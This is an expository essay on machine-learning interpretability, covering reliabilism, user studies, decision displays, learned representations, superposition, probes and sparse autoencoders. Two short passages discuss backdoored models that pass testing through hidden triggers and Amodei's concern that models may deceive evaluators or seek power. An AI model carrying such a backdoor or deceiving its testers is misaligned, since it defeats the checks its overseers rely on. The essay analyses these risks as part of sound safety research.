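Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) argues that people are justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, even when nobody can follow the process. They developed this general theory, "computational reliabilism", initially for computer simulations. They give four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation (checking that the program works as intended and agrees with observations), robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

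Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He considers an algorithm reliable if it usually produces true outputs, and he argues that a good track record is not enough to show this. He also looks at whether the algorithm fits established scientific knowledge and whether its results survive debate and replication. His main example is a 2016 neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photos, with an AUC of 0.954. Durán argues that tracing the facial measurements behind an output would not justify believing it, because facial traits alone are no basis for calling someone a criminal.

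Durán is right that a visible mechanism can still be bad, which is why seeing it is useful. Someone who learns that a network labels a man a criminal because of the curve of his mouth has a reason not to believe the label. Similarly, the asthma rule gave the doctors a reason not to trust the pneumonia model, despite its good test results.

A more radical objection is that people should stop asking for interpretability and pursue their actual aims directly. The word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is a poor guide to solving any particular problem. A bank worried about discrimination can compare its model's decisions for men and women with similar finances without knowing how the model reaches them. This is good advice when people can name and measure what they care about, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument concerns cases where they cannot. The pneumonia researchers,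 for example, would not have listed "asthma must not lower risk" as a requirement before they saw the rule.

### What a downloaded model lacks

These objections show that justified confidence does not always require interpretability, but they rely on other grounds for confidence. Aspirin has a track record, its composition stays the same, its makers are accountable for it, and nobody designs it to fool the people who test it. A downloaded model may lack several of these advantages.

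A popular base model has some track record, although mostly on other people's tasks. A fine-tune that a stranger uploaded last week has none, and we can't assume the base model's record applies, because the fine-tune may behave differently. A track record also has to come from conditions similar to those in which the model will be used. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for diagnosing and treating cancer. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

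Downloaded models do best on stability, because the user keeps a fixed copy. Models that change after release cause difficulties for reliabilists. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses medical systems that change in this way, and considers the proposal that when a doctor and a system disagree, the more reliable of the two should prevail. It concludes that computational reliabilism cannot yet settle such disagreements. Keeping the same file avoids the updates, but the inputs can still change.

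A drug company has a legal identity and a regulator, while the person who uploaded a model may be known only by a username. A user harmed by the model may have nobody to hold accountable.

The possibility of an adversary makes the biggest difference. Aspirin works the same way inside and outside a trial, but a model with a backdoor can behave well throughout testing, because whoever planted the backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to type. Statistical reasoning from a sample then fails, because it assumes that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, and an attacker will deliberately send one that does not.

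The argument from untested inputs is therefore stronger for a stranger's model than for models in general. But a user who needs interpretability because she has no track record to go on may still be unable to understand the model's mechanism. She then has neither basis for justified confidence in the model and should limit what she lets it do.

### Does seeing the model improve people's judgement?

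Even a readable model helps only if people make good use of what they read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments and 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments in New York City. One group had no model. The other four had help from a model that was a weighted sum of either two or eight of an apartment's characteristics. For each version of the model, one group could see the weights and another could not.

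The researchers chose apartments where the two models' rounded predictions agreed, with one exception, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the model looked. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-characteristic model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-characteristic black box. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, since it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

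The most surprising result was that participants who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it gave far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights, including the one responsible, stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, they also made larger errors than the black-box groups, and people with no model did best.

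A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, produced similar results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they knew about the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. These results suggest that the weights had distracted people from noticing that an apartment was unusual.

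*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) offers a version of reliabilism. It proposes complementarity, where a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, as one sign that their joint outputs are reliable. The first apartment experiment found no complementarity. The model alone did best on ordinary apartments, and people alone did best on the real unusual one.

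Larger models are harder to understand. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people models of types that researchers usually consider interpretable. They asked them to work out a model's output for a given input, and how it would change if the input changed slightly. Participants became less accurate as the number of arithmetic operations increased, and a language model with 8 billion weights performs billions of operations for each token.

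The apartment experiments are limited as evidence. The participants were laypeople doing a low-stakes task for a small fee, and the finding about mistakes depends on two apartments. The participants also did not see the fluent written explanations that a chat assistant can produce, which might affect reliance differently.

The participants saw the weights while pricing one apartment, whereas the pneumonia researchers read the rules before anyone used the model on patients and had time to ask doctors about a rule that looked wrong. Readability may therefore help people more when they inspect a model than when they use it from day to day, and someone who downloads a model often has to do both.

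### Amodei's safety case

Some people see inspection as essential to the safety of the most capable AI systems. In his April 2025 post *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that many of the risks of AI result from its opacity, which prevents developers from reliably predicting harmful behaviour or ruling it out. Developers also find jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's restrictions, only by trying them.

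Amodei thought that testing was particularly weak against deception. If a model may be misleading people, its outward behaviour is unreliable evidence. He compared relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist: the answer might tell you something, but you would not want to depend on it. This is the argument from untested inputs with an extra difficulty, since the model itself might be the adversary.

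Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though Amodei's own forecast was less ambitious. He would bet strongly on a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely powerful systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it was unclear what companies should be required to do.

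Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, so he has an interest in this. The larger difficulty is that a method can detect most problems and still miss a particular one. A clean scan is reassuring only if the method usually finds the problem when it is there, and we can learn that by testing the method on models with known faults. Trust in the scan would then rest on a track record, as the reliabilists recommend, but it would be the tool's record rather than the model's.

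In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think that interpretability, if people can trust it, could identify the causes of unwanted behaviour, expose faulty mechanisms that invalidate a model's outputs, and predict failures before they happen. They argue that to do so, its methods must produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. Gao and colleagues made such a claim when they predicted a bracket error, but it concerned one circuit in a small model.

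## How does interpreting a model differ from interpreting its representations?

Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit was a claim about how a model works. Interpretability researchers also make claims about what a model does, how best to present it to a person, and how it encodes its inputs. Each kind of claim needs different evidence, and people easily confuse the last two because researchers call both "representation".

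A function is a relation between inputs and outputs, and a model is a particular way of computing it. The tidy and untidy "exclusive or" networks are different models that compute the same function. A display is the form in which people see a model, such as a tree, a table or a plot. Bibal and Frénay call this a representation, but researchers who study neural networks usually use that word for a learned representation, the pattern of activations that encodes a network's input at some layer.

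Knowing which function a model computes does not tell us how the model computes it. In *Pando* (2026), researchers trained language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, that match those of a decision tree with at most four tests per decision. They chose the tree, so they know which facts the correct decision depends on, but they do not claim that the trained models contain anything like a tree.

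### One loan rule in three displays

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or if the applicant has sufficient income and no past default. As a decision tree, this takes three tests:

- Does the applicant have a guarantor?
  - Yes: approve.
  - No: is the applicant's income sufficient?
    - No: refuse.
    - Yes: does the applicant have a past default?
      - Yes: refuse.
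      - No: approve.

As a table, it takes eight rows, one for each combination of answers:

| Guarantor | Sufficient income | Past default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | approve |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | approve |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

It also fits into two rules, with refusal for everyone else:

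- If the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
- If the applicant has sufficient income and no past default, approve.

The three displays agree on all eight kinds of applicant, but the programs a bank might run can still differ. Suppose an applicant has a guarantor but her file doesn't state her income. A program that follows the tree approves her without checking her income, while a program that looks up rows of the table can't find her row. An analyst who has seen only the table would not know which program the bank uses.

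Displays also grow at different rates as a model gains rules. A model might have ten rules, each of which approves applicants who meet two conditions, with no condition appearing twice. A tree that checks these rules in turn needs 2,046 tests, and a table needs 1,048,576 rows. The tree is so large because an applicant can fail a rule at either condition, and each failure leads to a separate copy of the tests for the remaining rules. Mues, Baesens and colleagues warn that this repetition can make trees too large for the experts who have to validate them. They discuss decision diagrams as an alternative. Branches can rejoin in a diagram, so it needs only 20 tests for the ten rules.

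Converting a decision tree into rules is easier than converting rules into a tree. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that any decision tree can become a set of rules, each as long as its corresponding branch, whereas a set of short rules may require a much deeper tree.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested how well people can use decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions involve a weighted sum of several inputs. Participants solved problems with each, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence in their answers. Tables did significantly better on all three measures, and participants voted them the easiest to use.

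*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experiment gave only limited support to the idea that performance depends on matching the display to the task. The idea seems plausible because a clerk with a complete file can go straight to one row of the loan table, while a refused applicant can see from the two rules what she would have to change. The paper adds that the participants were inexperienced students, that larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, and that questions about a model's logic were considerably harder than classifying one case. The success of tables may therefore not extend to models with many inputs, since each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows unless someone merges them.

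### Measuring the model or asking its users

Researchers measure interpretability in two ways. Heuristics are calculations on the model itself, such as the number of rules in a list or nodes in a tree. In user studies, people judge or use a model, which they can do only through a display.

Heuristics such as model size are easy to compute, and a training procedure can use them by searching for a model that is accurate and small. They remain common. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), for example, compares methods at fixed budgets of between 5 and 30 rules. Some researchers have justified a specific limit by citing a psychological theory that people can hold about seven items in mind at once.

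Counting parts works only for comparing models with the same kind of parts. A neural network, for example, has no rules to count. Description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down, can compare different kinds of models, but Bibal and Frénay point out that it depends on the coding scheme. For the loan rule, one scheme uses a table of the eight decisions in a fixed order, which takes 8 bits. Another records, for each rule and each condition, whether the rule requires a yes, requires a no or ignores the condition. That takes about 9.5 bits, so the table counts as simpler. For the ten rules with twenty conditions, the first scheme takes over a million bits and the second about 317.

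Another proposal, by Backhaus and Seiffert, scores any type of model out of three, with one point each for selecting the relevant inputs, providing typical examples of each class, and storing information about the boundary between classes in its parameters. A support vector machine, which classifies a new case by comparing it with stored training examples, scores one. The score allows comparisons across types of model but is the same for every support vector machine. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, suggest that a very simple support vector machine may be more interpretable than a very complex tree.

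Heuristics also don't account for meaning, such as whether the reader knows what the inputs stand for. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) gives the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply this model, but it doesn't match anything people know about weather.

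User studies can compare models of any type and can take meaning into account, but their results depend on what the researchers ask. Fürnkranz and his colleagues showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, about traffic accidents, cities, films and mushrooms, and asked which rule was more plausible. Participants didn't have to check whether the rules were true. Nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people showed no general preference for shorter rules, and on two of the four topics people slightly preferred longer ones.

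Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish a model's plausibility from its comprehensibility. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. A person may find a long rule more convincing and still apply it wrongly, so a preference for longer rules would not contradict the finding that larger models led to worse answers.

People can predict a model's decisions without knowing the rule behind them. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants predicted at least 80% of an AI's decisions correctly. When the researchers asked them what rule the AI was following, only 12 stated it correctly, 9 gave a wrong rule and 2 reported no pattern. The numbers are small and the researchers treat them as exploratory, but they are evidence against defining interpretability solely by whether people can predict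 a model's decisions.

The results of user studies are also hard to turn into a quantity that a training procedure can use. And when participants struggle, the cause may be either the model or the way it is displayed. Piltaver and his colleagues designed a survey to separate the two. Some of its tasks vary the size and structure of a decision tree, while in another, participants see the same tree in two visual styles and choose the one that is easier to understand.

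### Can people compare anything except displays?

Bibal and Frénay raise the more radical possibility that people compare the interpretability of displays, never of models, because they see a model only through a display. One could even say that people compare only particular drawings, since a badly drawn decision tree can be unreadable.

A model can be interpretable in its own right, even though a user study observes only how well people understand the display they are shown. Suppose a bank approves exactly those applicants who answer yes to an odd number of twenty questions. A tree for this rule has over a million tests, and a list of if-then rules has 524,288 entries, each with twenty conditions. Yet the first sentence of this example describes the rule completely. We can therefore call a model interpretable to a person if some accurate display of it exists that the person could understand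 in reasonable time. This depends on the model and the person, not on which display the person sees.

Finding a good display of a model proves that the model is interpretable, but failing to find one proves little. Nobody has found a complete, readable display of a large language model or shown that one is impossible.

Drawing on earlier work, Bibal and Frénay suggest that people building a model first find out which type of display their users understand best, and then choose the most accurate model that fits it. Someone who already has a model must instead make a display that fits the model or an approximation of it. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) compared how compactly tables and diagrams could show rules that an algorithm had extracted from neural networks. Rudin's objection to explanations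 applies to such a table, since the table shows the extracted rules rather than the network.

### One function, many learned representations

A learned representation belongs to the model, so it may seem a more solid object of study than a display. But networks that compute the same function can have very different learned representations. Here is a linear network, meaning one without the max operation, which outputs its first input and ignores its second:

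h1 = x1

h2 = x2

y = h1

And here is another:

h1 = (x1 − x2)/√2

h2 = (x1 + x2)/√2

y = (h1 + h2)/√2

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives y = (x1 − x2 + x1 + x2)/2 = x1, so the two networks compute the same function. The new network rotates every point (h1, h2) by 45 degrees, and its output weights undo the rotation.

Let x1 be an applicant's income and x2 her age, both suitably scaled. For the input (3, 1), the rotated network's hidden units are about 1.41 and 2.83, and its output is 3. For (3, 5), they are about −1.41 and 5.66, and the output is still 3. Someone who inspected the network one unit at a time would find that both units depend on age and both affect the output. They might wrongly conclude that the model takes age into account, when the two effects of age actually cancel.

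*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes in general how the hidden layer of a linear network can change while the network computes the same function. If the hidden layer's weights form a matrix (a grid of numbers) W1 and the output weights form a matrix W2, the network multiplies its input by W2W1. Let Q be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo its effect. Replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. A rotation keeps the distances between points in the hidden layer, but other choices of Q can stretch some directions more than others. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in which inputs they represent as similar. The researchers made the hidden layer of one linear network arrange its inputs in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs.

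Most of these changes no longer preserve the output once the layer is nonlinear. If each hidden unit in the two networks above also applies max(0, ·), the unrotated network still outputs 1 for the input (1, 3). In the rotated network, max(0, ·) changes h1 from about −1.41 to 0, which raises the output to 2.

Networks that use this max operation, called ReLU, still allow two kinds of change whatever their weights. You can reorder the units, and you can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number if you divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The tidy "exclusive or" network became the untidy one this way, with factors of 0.8 and 1.6. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, credits *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey and colleagues, 2022) with a general treatment of such changes, and confirms that combinations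 of these two are the only invertible linear changes that can pass through a ReLU layer in this way. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports a similar result for GELU and sigmoid, two other common nonlinear operations, for which every permitted change also combines reordering with rescaling.

Individual units are therefore less arbitrary in a ReLU layer than in a linear one, but the layer's representations can still change without affecting the network's output. Braun and his colleagues describe two ways to do this: you can duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit that responds to anything you like and set its outgoing weights to zero. They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still assigned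 every training image to the same class, although its exact outputs may have changed.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce representations that form a picture of an elephant. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that the networks least disturbed by random errors in their weights all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and that the training data determine this pattern. A network can perform well on new data, or be robust to noise in its inputs, without having this pattern. Their experiments with ReLU networks were consistent with this. They consider the result compatible with the view that gradient descent favours such solutions, which would explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations. But someone who downloads a model cannot be sure that nobody altered it after ordinary training.

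### Readable representations and readable use

Understanding a layer involves learning what its activations encode and what the rest of the network does with them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020) built and tested concept bottleneck models, which make the first task easier. Such a model must predict a set of human-named concepts, then predict its answer from those concepts alone. To build one, they resized a layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to match human labels for its concept.

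"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes models that first predict concepts chosen by people, then use those predictions to reach an answer. One graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. If a radiologist realises that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct the model's value for that concept, and the model will recalculate the grade. The x-ray model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, but the best bird model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

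The two models differ in what happens after the concepts. The bird model calculates a weighted sum of the attributes for each species, so a person can look up how much a black wing counts towards "crow". The x-ray model passes its ten concepts through another small neural network. Together with two other cases, they show that a readable representation and a readable use of it can occur separately:

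| | Readable use | Unreadable use |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable representation** | Bird model: named attributes, then one weighted sum per species | X-ray model: named clinical concepts, then a three-layer network |
| **Unreadable representation** | Rotated linear network: mixed units, then a simple sum | Middle layer of an ordinary language model |

These are differences of degree. The last part of the x-ray model has only ten inputs, so someone could learn a good deal about it by varying one concept at a time. The rotated network is also easy to decode, but a large image classifier may end with a weighted sum of thousands of units that nobody has named.

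A unit can encode more than its name suggests. Suppose the bone-spur unit outputs 0.91 for a spur with a narrow joint and 0.89 for a spur without one. Both outputs correctly indicate a spur, but the difference also gives later layers information about the joint. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts, as in this example, from leakage about the final answer, where a predicted concept carries more information about the answer than the concept's true value does. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that leakage makes these models both less interpretable and harder to correct. For example, a radiologist who changes 0.91 to 1 may unintentionally change the information about the joint that later layers receive.

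Training the later layers on the true concepts instead of the predicted ones prevents them from learning to exploit such details. When Koh and colleagues did this, the bird model's error rose to 24.0%. Some of their best bird model's accuracy may therefore have come from leakage, although training the two parts together could also have helped in legitimate ways.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the answer in several variants of concept bottleneck models, each trained once. A standard model scored 0.052 and a variant called ECBM scored 0.002, where zero means no leakage. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A user could read every concept correctly and still not know how the model reached its answer.

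The step from image to concepts is also still a deep network. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to look for the parts of the input behind each concept and found nothing that corresponded to its meaning. Such methods can be unreliable, which weakens this evidence. Still, predicting a concept accurately doesn't show that the model relies on the same parts of the image a person would.

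People can also convert an existing network into a concept bottleneck model, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions several methods. Converting a downloaded model would produce a second model, and Rudin's objection would apply to that one too.

### From representation to behaviour

A learned representation limits what a network can do. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, and no connection bypasses that layer, the network must give them the same output. For example, if a layer contains only an applicant's income, the output can depend on her age only as far as income reveals it.

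We learn much less from finding information in a layer, because the network may not use it. The rotated network encodes age completely, but its output never depends on age. To discover this, a researcher has to follow the weights onwards, or change the activations and see what happens to the output. The change has to correspond to a change in age alone, which moves h1 and h2 by equal amounts in opposite directions and leaves the output the same. Raising h1 alone by 1 raises the output by about 0.71, but this doesn't show that age matters, because it corresponds to a different income as well as a different age.

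Researchers also learn what a unit encodes from a sample of inputs, so their conclusions may not hold for inputs they haven't tested. Koh and his colleagues acknowledge that a model can predict concepts accurately on skewed test data by relying on accidental correlations. In their bird dataset, they gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore do well by recognising the species and reporting its usual wing colour, even when the photograph doesn't show the wing. Its "black wing" unit would then wrongly activate for an unusually pale crow.

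Comparing the representations of two models has a similar limit. Braun and colleagues point out that a network's function can change entirely in its later layers while the representation in an earlier layer stays the same. A fine-tune and its base model may have identical activations at a middle layer and still respond differently to the same question, so someone checking the fine-tune would have to examine the later layers as well.

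## How well can the representations inside a neural network be read?

The small networks in earlier sections were easy to read because someone chose their weights by hand. Nobody labels the activations of a trained network, so researchers must guess what each one encodes and then find a way to check the guess, which is often the harder step.

### Single neurons

Units in a hidden layer are also called neurons. The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many inputs through the network and look at which ones activate that neuron most. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that people could find meaningful algorithms in a network by studying its neurons and their connections. Their evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Some of its neurons responded to simple things such as curves, but one neuron deeper in the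 network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

A neuron that seems to respond to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. You can infer very little about the input from this neuron's activity alone. Other neurons look much more specific, and a few respond only to French.

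Looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly is a weak test of what it represents, because people easily find something in common among a handful of pictures. A better test is to label the neuron and use the label to predict its response to new inputs. In 2023, OpenAI automated this for GPT-2 XL, one of its early language models. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of a neuron based on text that activated it, then predicted the neuron's activations on other text using only that explanation.

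*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, had a short explanation that captured more than half the variance in their activations. (An explanation captures half the variance if predictions based on it have half the squared error of always guessing the neuron's average.) A low score might mean that a neuron has several unrelated meanings, or that it has one meaning that GPT-4 failed to spot or that is hard to describe briefly.

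Single neurons are somewhat easier to interpret than arbitrary combinations of neurons. Robohub's *peering into neural networks* describes an experiment in which MIT researchers automatically matched parts of a scene-recognition network to visual concepts. Random combinations of neurons picked out about 80% fewer concepts than single neurons did. This fits the earlier point that individual neurons are less arbitrary in a nonlinear layer than in a linear one. Random combinations are a weak baseline, though, and a carefully chosen combination might still be easier to interpret than any single neuron.

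### Superposition

For several years, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as "contains a cat". If every feature had its own neuron, a layer with 1,000 neurons could encode only 1,000 features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can encode more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

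Here is how a layer with two neurons can encode three features. Each feature has a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−½, √3/2)

C = (−½, −√3/2)

When one feature is active, the two neurons take the values in its direction, and when several are active, the neurons take the sum of those features' directions. You can read a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the two results.

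| Active features | Neuron values | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| A and B | (½, √3/2) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is active, a threshold of ¾ recovers it perfectly. If two are active, each reads ½ and the threshold misses both. A threshold of ¼ would catch them, but a reading of ½ might also come from one feature at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when nothing is active.

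Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is active on 1 input in 100, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, so the network can represent a third feature with only occasional mistakes. If each is active half the time, more than half of the inputs with any active feature have at least two, and the arrangement is nearly useless.

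This problem gets worse with more features. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that together represent five concepts, and notes that if "dog" and "heart" are both active, the network might interpret the result as "apple".

A person studying the two neurons one at a time would see that the first is positive for A and negative for both B and C. If B were poetry and C were dice, a pairing that *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions for a real vision neuron, the first neuron would seem to lump them together for no reason. They would share it only because the layer has more features to represent than neurons.

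Superposition is a hypothesis about why the polysemanticity observed in neurons happens. The rotated network in the previous section had polysemantic units without superposition, since it stored two features in two units, so a polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence of superposition. If a layer is in superposition, labelling its neurons one by one will not work, and researchers have to find the directions that represent features instead, without knowing how many there are.

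### Probes

If you know which feature you want, you can search for its direction with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. To test whether a layer of a language model encodes tense, for example, you could run 10,000 sentences through the model, half of them in the past tense, and record the layer's activations for each. You then train a weighted sum of those activations to separate the two groups, and test it on new sentences. If it is right 95% of the time, the layer contains information about tense, and the weights give a direction for it.

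If a probe is trained to detect past tense, but the past-tense sentences all came from novels and the others from news reports, it may have found a direction for fiction instead. Testing it on more sentences from the same two sources would not reveal the mistake.

A powerful probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the labels. The labels were unrelated to anything the network had learned, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

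For example, suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy, but the first scores 70% on the control task and the second 93%. The second probe could have got most of its 97% by memorising words, so its result is much less informative about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer, which were popular at the time, had this problem more than simple weighted sums did.

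A failed probe can be just as misleading. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board, but probes with a hidden layer could recover from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. Probes without a hidden layer did badly, which suggested that the model encoded the board in a complicated way. Neel Nanda later showed that these simpler probes worked well if they were trained to predict whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

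Even a selective probe for the right property only shows that the information is present. A layer can encode a property completely without the output depending on it, as the rotated network did with age. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations while it runs and compare the output with the output of an unchanged run. Li and colleagues altered their Othello model's activations until the probe decoded a board with one piece flipped. The model's predicted moves then mostly matched the legal moves for the altered board. The probe had therefore found information that the model used to predict moves.

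Anthropic has tried similar experiments on its Claude models. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how researchers boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made Claude bring up the bridge in its answers, even when it was irrelevant, until they reversed the boost. In another experiment, they asked Claude to continue the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" in rhyme. Features for the word "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead.

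The rabbit experiment is the more informative of the two because it changed a feature that was already active and showed that the output depended on it. Boosting the bridge feature far beyond its usual strength shows that it can affect the output, but the model might respond to such an extreme value in ways it never does in normal use.

Superposition makes even small interventions hard to interpret. In the three-feature example, suppose B is active, so the readings for A, B and C are −½, 1 and −½. A researcher tries to switch on A by adding its direction to the activations. The readings become ½, ½ and −1, so the reading for B has halved as well. If the output changes, either the rise in A or the fall in B could be responsible.

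When removing part of a network changes nothing, the result is also ambiguous, because another part may carry the same information and take over. Replacing an activation with its value from another real input, as Gao and colleagues did with the quotation mark, avoids the most extreme values but doesn't solve these problems.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and most interventions require a researcher to choose a feature in advance. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find features without specifying them first. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

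It works in two steps. Let x be the layer's activations for some input. The encoder turns x into a longer list of numbers f, none of them negative, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is a direction, and each number in f is the strength of that direction for this input. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many inputs:

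‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large if the sum of directions doesn't match the activations. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ determines how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to use fewer features. (The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions enormous.)

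Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, web requests, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A human evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much more interpretable. Artificially activating a feature also changed the model's output predictably.

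Some of the features were strange. One was active on the word "the", especially in writing about materials science. This makes more sense given the feature's effect on the output, which is to raise the probability of words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering". A label based only on the inputs would have been true but would have left out this effect.

Sparse autoencoders also worked on InceptionV1, the network where polysemantic neurons first caused problems. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to find features that were not apparent from single neurons and to split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

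But the training objective rewards short descriptions, and the shortest description may not use the network's own features. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, the neurons have the values (½, √3/2) when A and B are both active. An autoencoder can describe this as A at strength 1 plus B at strength 1, for a total of 2. If it has room for a fourth direction, it can add (½, √3/2), which has length 1, and describe the same activations with that single feature at strength 1. This halves the penalty. If A is "red" and B is "triangle", the autoencoder now has a feature for red triangles, although the network represents "red" and "triangle" separately.

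Sparse autoencoders have a version of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found with saliency maps. They find features that people can label even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. This may be because the text itself has structure that remains after a random calculation. Some features in trained models clearly do come from learning, but the usual overall scores often don't show whether an autoencoder has found them.

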